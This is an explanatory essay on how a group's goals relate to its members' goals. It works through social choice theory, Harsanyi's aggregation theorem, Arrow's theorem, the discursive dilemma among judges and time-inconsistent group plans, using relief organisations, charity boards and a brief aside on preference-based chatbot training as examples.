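# Collective goals and individual goals: how each is derived from the other, and whether aims such as avoiding suffering apply to whole systems

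## What does it mean for a group, as opposed to its members, to have a goal?

People speak of firms, juries, electorates and ant colonies as having goals, as individuals do. A collective goal is an ordering of outcomes by how good they are for, or according to, a group or whole system. An individual objective is what one member tries to maximise, whether the member chose it or a designer assigned it. Aggregation builds a collective goal from the members' objectives, as when voters rank candidates and a voting rule turns the rankings into a result. Social choice theory studies aggregation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the inputs may be votes, preferences, judgments or levels of welfare. Decomposition starts with a collective goal that is already settled, such as one a founder wrote into a charter, and derives an objective or duty for each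 member from it. For example, a hospital decomposes the goal of reducing infections when it tells each nurse how often to wash their hands.

Suppose that a relief organisation receives a single instruction: avoid suffering. Real relief bodies work under something close to it. The ICRC's *Our Fundamental Principles*, which sets out the principles of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, commits the Movement to "prevent and alleviate human suffering wherever it may be found". Short as it is, the instruction has three readings. On the distributive reading, no member of the group may suffer. On the total reading, the sum of suffering over all the members must be as small as possible. On the corporate reading, the organisation itself must not suffer. (For the distributive and total readings, count as members the people in the organisation's care.)

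An invented example shows how the two readings differ. Ten people live in a camp, and the organisation can afford one of two plans. Plan A leaves all ten slightly hungry, each with a suffering of 1 on an agreed scale. Plan B feeds nine of them properly, which brings them to 0, and leaves the tenth, who needs an operation, at 8. Neither plan meets the goal on the distributive reading, which is all or nothing and so can't rank them. On the total reading, plan B is better because 8 is less than 10. Bringing everyone to 0 would meet the goal on both readings, but relief organisations seldom have enough money to do that.

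Unlike a plain sum, the Red Cross principle of impartiality also commits the Movement to "give priority to the most urgent cases of distress". The most urgent case in the camp is the person at 8, who gets no help under plan B. The rule and the sum often favor the same choice, since a bandage tends to do most good for whoever is bleeding most. They conflict when helping the worst-off person means giving up more relief elsewhere than that help brings.

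The corporate reading sounds odd, and whether an organisation can suffer at all is a hard question, but an organisation can certainly go bankrupt, split or lose its good name. These things happen to the organisation and not, in the same sense, to any driver or nurse it employs. The Red Cross principles give some weight to this sort of harm. The Movement takes no sides in hostilities "in order to continue to enjoy the confidence of all". That confidence is in the Movement as a whole, which guards it for the sake of the people it wants to reach. An organisation that guarded its reputation for its own sake might pull out of a dangerous district where people still needed it, and would then be following the corporate reading at the expense of the other two.

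### Who holds the goal

The three readings differ over whose suffering counts, which is a separate question from who holds the goal. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes. An aggregate attitude summarises the members' attitudes under some rule, such as a majority or an average. A common attitude is one that every member holds, while believing that the others hold it, believing that the others believe this too, and so on. A corporate attitude belongs to a group agent, which is an organised group, such as a firm or a court, that forms and acts on its own goals and judgments. The holder of a goal and its content can vary independently. For example, a court may aim to minimise the total suffering of the people its rulings affect, and a scattered public may wish, in aggregate, for a charity to survive.

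An aggregate goal depends on the rule used to combine the members' goals. Suppose five households along a road must share one clinic, and want it at kilometres 0, 0, 1, 9 and 10. The average is kilometre 4, the median is kilometre 1, and the most popular spot is kilometre 0. Each could be called the place where "the village" wants its clinic. List holds that there is no fact about a group's aggregate attitude apart from a rule, and cites the political scientist William Riker, who denied on similar grounds that a "will of the people" exists independently of the voting procedure. An aggregate goal also need not guide anyone's actions. A pollster can report what a generation of teenagers likes even if the teenagers share only their dates of birth and have never thought of themselves as a group.

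Common attitudes have a greater effect on what people do. List draws on a study by Mackie of the campaign that ended footbinding in China, in which parents formed associations and pledged publicly not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. If families had changed their minds privately, each would have had to guess what the others intended. The public pledge let every family know what the rest intended, and know that the rest knew it too. Mistaken beliefs about other people's attitudes can also sustain collective behavior. If all the subjects of a regime hate it, but each believes that the others support it, they may go on cooperating with it for years, and the population then appears from the outside to have a goal that none of its members holds.

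Philosophers have long disputed how far all this reduces to facts about individuals. Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that we ascribe a state of mind to a group only as an indirect way of ascribing it to its members, so that a "determined" working class just means that all or most workers are determined. List accepts this for aggregate attitudes and regards corporate attitudes as the least reducible. Many philosophers go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* lists among widely accepted claims that the attitudes people hold together are not a simple sum or distributive pattern of individual ones. Govier's *Duets, Cartoons, And Tragedies* (2006) adds that only groups can do certain things, such as perform a choral work, reach a jury decision or win a soccer game. But a group's goal could still be nothing more than its members' goals even when only the group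 can achieve it, as when every singer in a choir wants the piece sung.

### Utility, unanimity and equilibrium

Stating exactly how goals combine requires numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A collective goal in this form is usually written G. Most choices have uncertain results, and Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of such a choice as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a relief coordinator's utility is the number of people a convoy reaches. The mountain road has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 100 people and a 20 per cent chance of reaching nobody, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The coast road reaches 70 people for certain. An expected-utility agent, one whose choices maximise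 the expected value of a single utility function, sends the convoy over the mountain.

Many sensible people would take the coast road. Expected utility theory can accommodate them if each further person reached adds a little less to their utility than the one before. It has more trouble if they dislike the risk itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists four major challenges to it: risk aversion, infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, and imprecise probabilities.

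The weakest common requirement on a group's preferences is the Pareto condition. If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group, and if every member is indifferent, so is the group. This is hard to object to, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one awkward case. Two men both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting, because each overestimates his chance of winning. If each puts his own chance at 80 per cent, they cannot both be right, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. The problem comes from uncertainty, since the two men would not agree if the options were fully specified outcomes, such as this man dead and that man alive.

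Members of a group may all prefer one outcome to another and still bring about the worse one. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) introduces with two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Each entry in the table lists Tanya's utility first, and higher numbers are better.

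| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya stays silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Tanya confesses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets 3 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. If he confesses, she gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. She does better to confess whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So they both confess and get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by staying silent. Mutual confession is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no member gains by changing its own choice alone. But both prisoners prefer mutual silence, so any collective goal that meets the Pareto condition must rank it above mutual confession.

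This does not depend on selfishness. Two relief agencies that each care only about relieving suffering in their own district can face the same payoffs as the prisoners. Suppose each district starts with 1 unit of relief, and either agency can lend its trucks to the other, which reduces relief in its own district by 1 unit and increases it in the other by 2. If both lend, each district ends with 2 units. If neither lends, each stays at 1. If only one lends, its own district drops to 0 and the other rises to 3.

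The dilemma depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, whereas adding their payoffs requires their units to be comparable. The outcome with the largest sum also need not be mutual silence. In the table, the sum is largest when both stay silent, at 4. If the reward for confessing alone rises from 3 to 5, the rankings and the dilemma stay the same, but the largest sum is now 5, which the pair reaches when one goes free and the other takes the long sentence. The Pareto condition does not rank that outcome against mutual silence, because the players disagree about which is better. With these payoffs, both could also improve on mutual silence by each independently staying silent with probability 3/4, which gives each an expected utility of 2.125 rather than 2.

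The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prison story for an audience of psychologists. The two colleagues did not settle into constant defection (defecting corresponds to confessing in Tucker's story). John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report, replied that this did not make defection irrational in a single round, since a player who expects many more rounds faces a different game.

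### Composition and division

Results like these look more surprising than they are because of a common error, the fallacy of composition, which is to assume without justification that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. Finocchiaro (2013), in *Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms*, quotes an example from an economics textbook by Samuelson and Nordhaus, in which people at a football game stand up to get a better view, but once everybody is standing, nobody's view has improved. It is a fallacy to conclude that all will see better if all stand because any one spectator who stands sees better. One spectator gains by standing only because the people in front are sitting. If standing is also tiring, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma with thousands of players. Each person is better off standing whatever the rest do, but when everyone stands, they have the same view as when they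 were all seated, and they are more tired.

The fallacy of division is the opposite mistake, inferring that the parts have a property because the whole has it. A machine can be heavy although every part in it is light. One reason is that many light parts can add up to a large weight. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give another in *The fallacies of composition and division*: people call a part light by comparison with the same part in another material, and a machine light by comparison with other machines, so the standard shifts between the premise and the conclusion. They propose that a property transfers between parts and whole only if it is absolute, meaning that it involves no such comparison, and does not depend on how the parts fit together. Being white meets both conditions, so a white chair has white legs. Being poisonous does not, because it depends on how the ingredients combine: sodium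 and chlorine are both poisonous, but together they make table salt. A soccer team of world-class players may not be world-class itself, both because teams have to meet different standards than players do and because the players may not suit one another.

One of their examples illustrates the difference between the distributive and total readings. An elephant eats more than a mouse, but it does not follow that elephants eat more than mice in total, because there are far more mice. An official makes the same mistake by concluding that one refugee camp contains more suffering than another because its average refugee is worse off.

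Finocchiaro doubts that the fallacy of composition is a single kind of error. Arguments from parts to wholes may be deductions, analogies or generalisations from a sample, and some of them are good. For example, every part of a machine has mass, so the machine has mass. He thinks the bad ones oversimplify the step from the small scale to the large. This seems right, and it suggests that the rule of van Eemeren and Grootendorst is best read as a warning that some properties do not transfer automatically from parts to wholes. Four triangles can form a larger triangle or a rectangle, so shape depends on arrangement and fails their rule, but anyone who knows the arrangement can infer the shape of the whole without fallacy.

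Whether a property passes from the members to the group, or from the group to the members, depends on conditions that can differ from one property to another. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst mention an irresolute cabinet whose ministers are all very resolute but want quite different things. The cabinet would be resolute if the ministers wanted the same thing, or if they had a rule for settling their differences and the cabinet stuck to what the rule decided.

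## Can the members' objectives be added up into one objective for the group?

A group whose members disagree, like the irresolute cabinet, needs some rule for settling their differences. One rule is to add: multiply each member's utility by a weight, sum the results, and choose the option with the highest total. This looks like one rule among many. But in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that makes it the only possible one, provided that the members and the group are all expected-utility agents and that the group's preferences meet the Pareto condition. The group's utility function must then have the form

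G(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

where x is an option, u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of the n members, a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights, and b is a constant that affects no choice. The options include lotteries, which yield various outcomes with probabilities that everyone accepts. For a lottery, each u is an expected utility.

The theorem's conclusion about the weights depends on the form of the Pareto condition. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that the half about indifference is enough to produce the formula, but some weights may then be negative. Even the full condition lets a group copy its chair, with a weight of 1 on the chair and 0 on everyone else. Guaranteeing every member a positive weight requires that the group also prefer an option whenever at least one member prefers it and the others are indifferent.

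The proof starts with the vector of a lottery's expected utilities, one for each of the n members. If two lotteries have the same vector, every member is indifferent between them, so by the Pareto condition the group is too. G therefore depends only on the vector. If a fair coin toss decides which of two lotteries to run, each member's expected utility for this mixture is halfway between their expected utilities for the two lotteries. The group is also an expected-utility agent, so the value of G for the mixture is halfway between its values for the two. The same reasoning works for any other odds. So G turns every mixture of vectors into the same mixture of values, and the only functions that do this are linear, which means that G is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

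*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the same idea with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Consider two gambles on a coin flip. The first gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and gives them both coconuts on tails. The second gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Each of them faces the same odds in both gambles, so the group must be indifferent between the two. If two coconuts count as 0 for the group, then the value of giving both people the fruit they like equals the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

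Someone who cares about equal results may object to this step. The first gamble leaves Ann and Bob equally well off however the coin lands, while the second always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other without. Once the Pareto condition applies to gambles as well as to their outcomes, the group can't take that difference into account.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, write that Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point to an assumption that Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992, that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. Later proofs do without this assumption, but the weights may then not be unique. If two members have identical utility functions, for example, only the sum of their weights matters.

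### Two trustees and three projects

Suppose that a charity's two trustees, Mara and Jonas, must choose one project. The table gives their utilities.

| | Clinic | Well | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Jonas | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Jonas's score of 6 for the well means he is indifferent between the well for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the school and a 40 per cent chance of the clinic. With a weight of 1 on each trustee, the totals are 10 for the clinic, 13 for the well and 10 for the school, so the charity digs the well. With a weight of 3 on Mara and 1 on Jonas, the totals are 30, 27 and 10, so it builds the clinic. With a weight of 1 on Mara and 3 on Jonas, they are 10, 25 and 30, so it builds the school. The charity digs the well whenever Mara's share of the weight is between 4/11 and 2/3.

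So the theorem alone doesn't determine which project to choose, but it can rule one out. If the well were worth only 4 to each trustee, no weights would make it the best choice. Both trustees would prefer tossing a coin between the clinic and the school, which would give each trustee an expected utility of 5.

### Where the weights come from

Utilities have no natural unit. If Jonas's numbers were all ten times larger, they would describe the same preferences, including his preferences between lotteries. But with a weight of 1 on each trustee, the totals would be 10, 67 and 100, and the school would win. A weight has no meaning until the units are fixed, and weights and units together determine how large a gain to Mara makes up for a given loss to Jonas. According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that each observer would bring their own weighting. He later proposed choosing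 the members' utility functions so that the weights came out equal. This is always possible, but they object that no assumption of the theorem justifies it.

One way to fix the units is to set each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1, and then add with equal weights. Peitler and Schlag derive this rule by relaxing the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's proof that no acceptable method of combining preferences exists. The choice of scale can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. Separate prices give students a surplus of $10,000 and adults $61,250, while the single price gives them $2,500 and $80,000, so the single price has the higher total in dollars. On the scale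 from 0 to 1, separate prices give each group 0.25, while the single price gives students about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. If the groups are the same size, separate prices have the higher total on this scale.

The result also depends on which options are used to set each person's best and worst. Peitler and Schlag borrow a case from Pearce in which five children face two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale includes only these two options, losing one toy takes each of the four from 1 to 0, and the first option wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes possibilities in which one of the other children dies, losing a toy barely lowers a child's score, and the second option wins. Peitler and Schlag prove a theorem for each kind of scale. In this case only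 the wider scale gives a tolerable answer, so somebody has to decide which unavailable possibilities to include.

A different approach is to compare people's welfare directly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which says that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Together with the theorem, this principle lets the group use one utility scale for everyone and give everyone the same weight. But it requires comparisons such as whether Mara with her clinic is better off than Jonas with his school. Harsanyi thought that anyone who meets the theorem's conditions must act as if they made such comparisons, much as a rational gambler must act as if they assigned probabilities.

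In Harsanyi's second theorem, an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of the group, with that member's tastes. If the observer maximizes expected utility, she averages the members' utilities, which gives each of the n members a weight of 1/n. Mongin and Pivato doubt that an observer could imagine taking on all the relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, or even the same features of each.

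### Utility and welfare

Even if the trustees agree on units, they are adding utilities, which describe how people choose between lotteries. Treating the sum as total welfare is a further step, and Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi had not justified it. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $500. In their utility function, the second $500 must add more than the first. The second $500 might really do more for them, or they might just like to gamble. Their choices between lotteries fit both explanations equally well.

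Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why this matters with an example in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with a well-being of 5 each have the same total well-being as one person with 10 and another with 0. But their total utility is about 4.5, against 3.2 for the unequal pair, so the group prefers equality. This is prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, rather than utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with both, but it links the group's attitude to inequality with the members' attitude to risk. People with this utility function would also refuse to gamble their own well-being of 5 on an even chance of 10 or 0.

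Harsanyi was unimpressed by the objection and called Sen's separate measure of welfare a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks Harsanyi misunderstood Sen's point but was right not to accept it. On her account, the early utilitarians could say that one life went better than another, but their word "well-being" had no exact scale for saying that one improvement was twice as large as another. Similarly, a box "twice the size" of another may have sides twice as long or twice the volume. Harsanyi used lotteries to give the word a scale, and on that scale the group's good is a sum. If Greaves is right, Sen and Harsanyi were arguing about what "well-being" means. She accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem yields only a weighted sum of well-being.

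Her defence is weaker if another scale is equally reasonable. Health economists sometimes use one based on time: if four years with an illness are as good as one year in good health, a year with the illness counts as 1/4. A patient's choices between risky treatments may imply a different number. Greaves can reply that this only confirms that the word is ambiguous, but a hospital that has to rank treatments must still pick a scale, and Harsanyi's theorem guarantees a sum only on the scale that comes from lotteries. Mongin and Pivato accept that nothing in the theorem makes utility a measure of welfare, but they accuse the fiercest critics of wrongly concluding that utility cannot measure welfare from the fact that it might not.

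### A coin toss for a kidney

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe two patients with equal claims to the only available kidney. The case illustrates an objection the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The total is 1 if the hospital simply gives it to the first patient, and also 1 if the hospital tosses a coin, whichever way the coin lands. With equal weights, Harsanyi's theorem therefore implies that the hospital should be indifferent, yet many people think it ought to toss the coin, which gives the second patient what Diamond called a "fair shake". Unequal weights make the problem worse, because the hospital would then prefer to give the kidney to the patient with the larger weight.

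Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide for a group should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this assumed an answer to the question in dispute, which was what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that the patients have already been through what he called the "great lottery of life", in which each had an equal chance of being either of them, so a further coin toss would add no fairness. Mongin and Pivato cite Grant and colleagues, who reply that the chances of being one person or another need not follow the same rules as the chances of receiving one thing or another. One could also object that no such lottery took place.

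Harsanyi's defenders have a better answer: describe the outcomes more fully. If losing the kidney without having had a chance at it harms the second patient by 0.1, giving it directly to the first patient totals 0.9, and the coin toss is better. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that someone still has to say exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and show that this leads to no contradiction.

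Bradley and Stefánsson also explore giving up expected utility for the patients as well as for the hospital. Half a chance of a kidney might then be worth more to a patient than half a kidney's value. If a kidney is worth 1 to each patient and half a chance is worth 0.6, the coin toss totals 1.2, and a hospital that adds up the patients' values will choose it. They find that rank-dependent theories, in which the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible ones, need rather contrived assumptions to favor the toss. Their own theory, which treats chances themselves as things people can value, favors it more plausibly.

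People who favor the coin toss for the sake of equality must also decide whether they mean equal prospects or equal outcomes. Adler and Sanchirico, whom Mongin and Pivato cite, compare an option that gives one person 3 and another 1 for certain with a coin toss that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. The toss gives each person an expected 2, so their prospects are equal, but its outcome is always more unequal than that of the sure option. The sum is 4 in every case, so a group that follows Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights is indifferent between the two options.

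### Dividing a cake

Critics of weighted sums give an example in which a group can divide a good but can't strictly prefer an even split. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally, and they merge into a single expected-utility agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The merged agent gives all the cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets what, so the slightest advantage on one side would decide the matter.

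One reply is that people who really value every slice equally would not mind. They would prefer an even chance of slightly more than twice as much cake to the smaller amount for certain. Suppose the merged agent has ten hours for baking, and supplies are equally likely to favor Alice or Bob. An hour of baking makes 1.2 cakes for the person with the better supplies or 0.8 for the other. If the agent always splits its time equally, each person gets either 6 cakes or 4, for an average of 5. If it spends all ten hours on whoever has the better supplies, each gets either 12 cakes or none, for an average of 6. Before they know whom the supplies will favor, both prefer the second policy.

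Most people would be uneasy about risking all their cake, probably because the tenth slice matters less to them than the first. Maximizing a weighted sum then splits the cake. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, equal weights give Alice and Bob half the cake each, and weighting Alice twice as much as Bob gives her four fifths. So I think the reply rebuts the charge that adding is inherently unfair to one side.

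It helps Alice and Bob less if they can't bind themselves to an agreement. Whoever ends up with no cake has a strong reason to break it, and before they merge, each may gain by misreporting what they want.

### Different beliefs, unsettled preferences and new members

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose Mara thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 60 per cent and Jonas thinks it is 40 per cent. Mara considers betting on rain and Jonas against it, where the winner gains 10 units of utility and the loser loses 12. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so both want to bet, although together they will lose 2 units whatever the weather. If the group weights their utilities equally, it must either reject a bet that both members want or accept a certain loss.

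This is the problem of the two duellists again. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two members have different utility functions and agree on at least one comparison, the group can satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility only if both assign the same probability to every event. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 applying the Pareto condition only where the members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group then adds the members' utilities and averages their probabilities.

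Mongin and Pivato show how averaging people's probabilities can go wrong, with an example that can be adapted to a missing shipment. Two people both think there is a 49 per cent chance that it is at the first port, a 49 per cent chance that it is at the second, and a 2 per cent chance that it is still at sea. One then learns that it is not at the second port, and the other that it is not at the first. Each now assigns 96 per cent to the remaining port and 4 per cent to the sea, so their average for the sea is also 4 per cent. But anyone who had heard from both would know that the shipment is at sea.

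Other work drops completeness, the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon represent a member with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one, and the group's utility functions are again built from weighted sums. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) also finds that the group's utility must be a weighted sum when members leave some uncertain options unranked.

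*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second condition to the Pareto condition: the group may rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. Under both conditions, either all the members with any weight share a single probability distribution, or one member decides everything. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies a similar counterpart to the Pareto condition where the probabilities are given, and derives rules that respect forms of unanimity that the rules of Danan, Gajdos and Tallon do not. So when members can leave some comparisons undecided, the group's utility can still be a weighted sum of theirs, but differences in their beliefs remain a problem.

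A group may have infinitely many members, or the choice being made may affect who will exist. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) allows for infinite populations. It also does not assume continuity, which rules out, roughly, outcomes so bad that even the tiniest chance of one outweighs any ordinary gain. But an infinite population can still be fixed, and choices that affect who will exist raise a separate problem. Suppose ten people each have a utility of 5, and an eleventh would have a utility of 3. Adding the eleventh raises the sum from 50 to 53 but lowers the average from 5 to about 4.8. For a fixed population, the sum and the average always rank options the same way, so Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

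## Does a group of consistent members behave like one consistent agent?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group is an expected-utility agent, but few real groups set out to be one. Even if every member is consistent, a group's votes can produce circular preferences, its findings can contradict one another, it can make plans that it later drops, and acting on its forecasts can lead it to accept bets it is certain to lose.

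### Votes

Anna, Ben and Chloe sit on the board of a charity that can pay for a clinic, a well or a school. Anna ranks them clinic, well, school. Ben ranks them well, school, clinic, and Chloe ranks them school, clinic, well. In majority votes, the clinic beats the well because Anna and Chloe prefer it, the well beats the school because Anna and Ben prefer it, and the school beats the clinic because Ben and Chloe prefer it. Whichever project the board picks, two of the three members would prefer the same alternative, so the board has no favorite even though each member does.

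The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. If the board votes on two projects and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins. A chair who sets the order of voting can therefore decide the result.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Condorcet and his successors studied voting methods one at a time, while Kenneth Arrow wrote down what a good method should do and asked which methods do it. He proved that no rule for turning members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking meets all five of his conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings the members have (unrestricted domain). It must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering). If every member strictly prefers one option to another, the group must too (weak Pareto). The group's ranking of two options must depend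 only on how the members rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Finally, there must be no dictator, a member whose strict preferences the group always shares.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Suppose three members of a five-person board rank the projects in the order clinic, well, school, and the other two in the order well, school, clinic. The well gets 7 points, the clinic 6 and the school 2. If those two then move the school to last place, the clinic wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank the clinic against the well.

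The usual proof applies Condorcet's cycle to every possible rule. A set of members is decisive if the group must adopt any strict preference they all share. By the Pareto condition, the whole board is decisive. Any decisive set of two or more can be split into two camps. Suppose the first camp ranks the projects as Anna does, the second as Ben does, and everyone else as Chloe does. Both camps prefer the well to the school, so the group must too. If the group also ranks the well above the clinic, it adopts a preference that only Ben's camp holds. If not, it ranks the clinic at least as high as the well, and therefore above the school, which is a preference that only Anna's camp holds. By independence, that camp would prevail on the same pair whatever anyone thought of the remaining project, and a similar argument shows that it would prevail on every pair. So one of the two camps is decisive.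 Repeatedly splitting the decisive camp eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

Arrow's rules use only rankings because, he wrote, it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Harsanyi's weighted sum escapes the theorem by using how strongly each member prefers one option to another, but then somebody has to decide how Anna's units compare with Ben's. The economist Ian Little objected to the independence condition instead. If people's tastes change, he wrote, there is "a new world and a new order", and the new order need not resemble the old one in any particular way. This position is reasonable for an observer judging one society with known preferences, but it helps a board less, because a board has to adopt its voting rule before it sees the ballots.

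Developers of AI chatbots also have to choose a rule when they train a model on many people's preferences. A common method shows people pairs of answers and records which one they prefer. It then gives each answer a score, and uses a logistic curve to predict from the gap between two scores how often people will prefer one answer to the other. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Ranking answers by score then gives the same order as ranking them by wins, which is the Borda count. Suppose the five board members, with their original rankings, were rating three answers instead of three projects. The answer in the well's place would score highest, even though three of the five raters like the clinic's answer best. If the school's answer were left out of the comparisons, the clinic's answer would score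 highest instead. Some newer methods look for a random mixture of answers that no other answer beats more than half the time. With these five raters, the mixture is the clinic's answer alone. With Anna, Ben and Chloe as raters, it contains all three answers in equal shares.

### Verdicts

Groups also have to agree on what is true. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

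| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but the majority finds a contract, a breach and no liability, even though a contract and a breach together make the defendant liable. The defendant wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the contract and the breach and derives liability from the results. So two courts whose judges hold identical views can reach opposite verdicts.

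In a second, more extreme example, three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each premise still has two votes out of three. If the company votes on the premises and acts on the conclusion they imply, it will make a sacrifice that all its owners oppose, in breach of the Pareto condition.

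List and Pettit proved that other procedures share the problem with majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any combination of rational views, give no member special weight (anonymity), and treat all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same answer (systematicity). No such procedure can guarantee judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. For three judges, the table proves this. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have exactly two supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts the law. If it rejects them, it must hold the defendant liable, and so must accept the contract and breach it has just rejected.

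A court can avoid the contradiction by relaxing one of the requirements. It can let the presiding judge decide, or it can settle the premises first and derive the conclusion from them, if the judges agree on which propositions are the premises. It can also require a larger majority. With k propositions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency, which for three propositions means more than two thirds. Two judges out of three are exactly two thirds, so this court would reach no finding on any of the three propositions.

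Discussion may also help if it changes the members' views so that they can be lined up in one order where, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then reproduces the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent.

Many organisations run into the problem gradually. A political party may promise in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it has ruled out borrowing, it can keep both promises only by making those cuts, but a majority of its members may oppose them. The party must then overrule that majority or break a promise. List and Pettit conclude that groups can be reliably rational only by being less responsive to their members' views.

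This is a good reason to regard some organisations as group agents. The party's position in September depends on its record and its rules as well as on what most members now think about spending. But the party's independence from its members is limited, because individuals adopted the rules, and anyone who knew the rules, the record and all the members' views could work out its position.

### Plans

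*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) studies groups whose members are each consistent over time but differ in patience. A discount factor measures patience. With a factor of 0.9, one unit of utility next year is worth 0.9 now, and one unit in two years is worth 0.81. Suppose Paula's factor is 0.9 and Ivan's is 0.5. They choose together, giving equal weight to each person's valuation, and every option gives both of them the same utility when it arrives.

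| | Value to Paula | Value to Ivan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 13 next year | 11.7 | 6.5 | 18.2 |
| 10 in year ten | 3.487 | 0.010 | 3.497 |
| 13 in year eleven | 4.080 | 0.006 | 4.086 |

Paula would always wait an extra year to get 13 instead of 10, and Ivan never would. If they add their values with equal weight, they choose 10 now over 13 next year, but they plan to pass up 10 in year ten for 13 in year eleven. Ivan cares so little about anything ten years away that his impatience barely affects the total. When year ten arrives, they again face a choice between 10 now and 13 next year. If they still weight their values equally, they drop the plan and take the 10, although neither has changed their mind.

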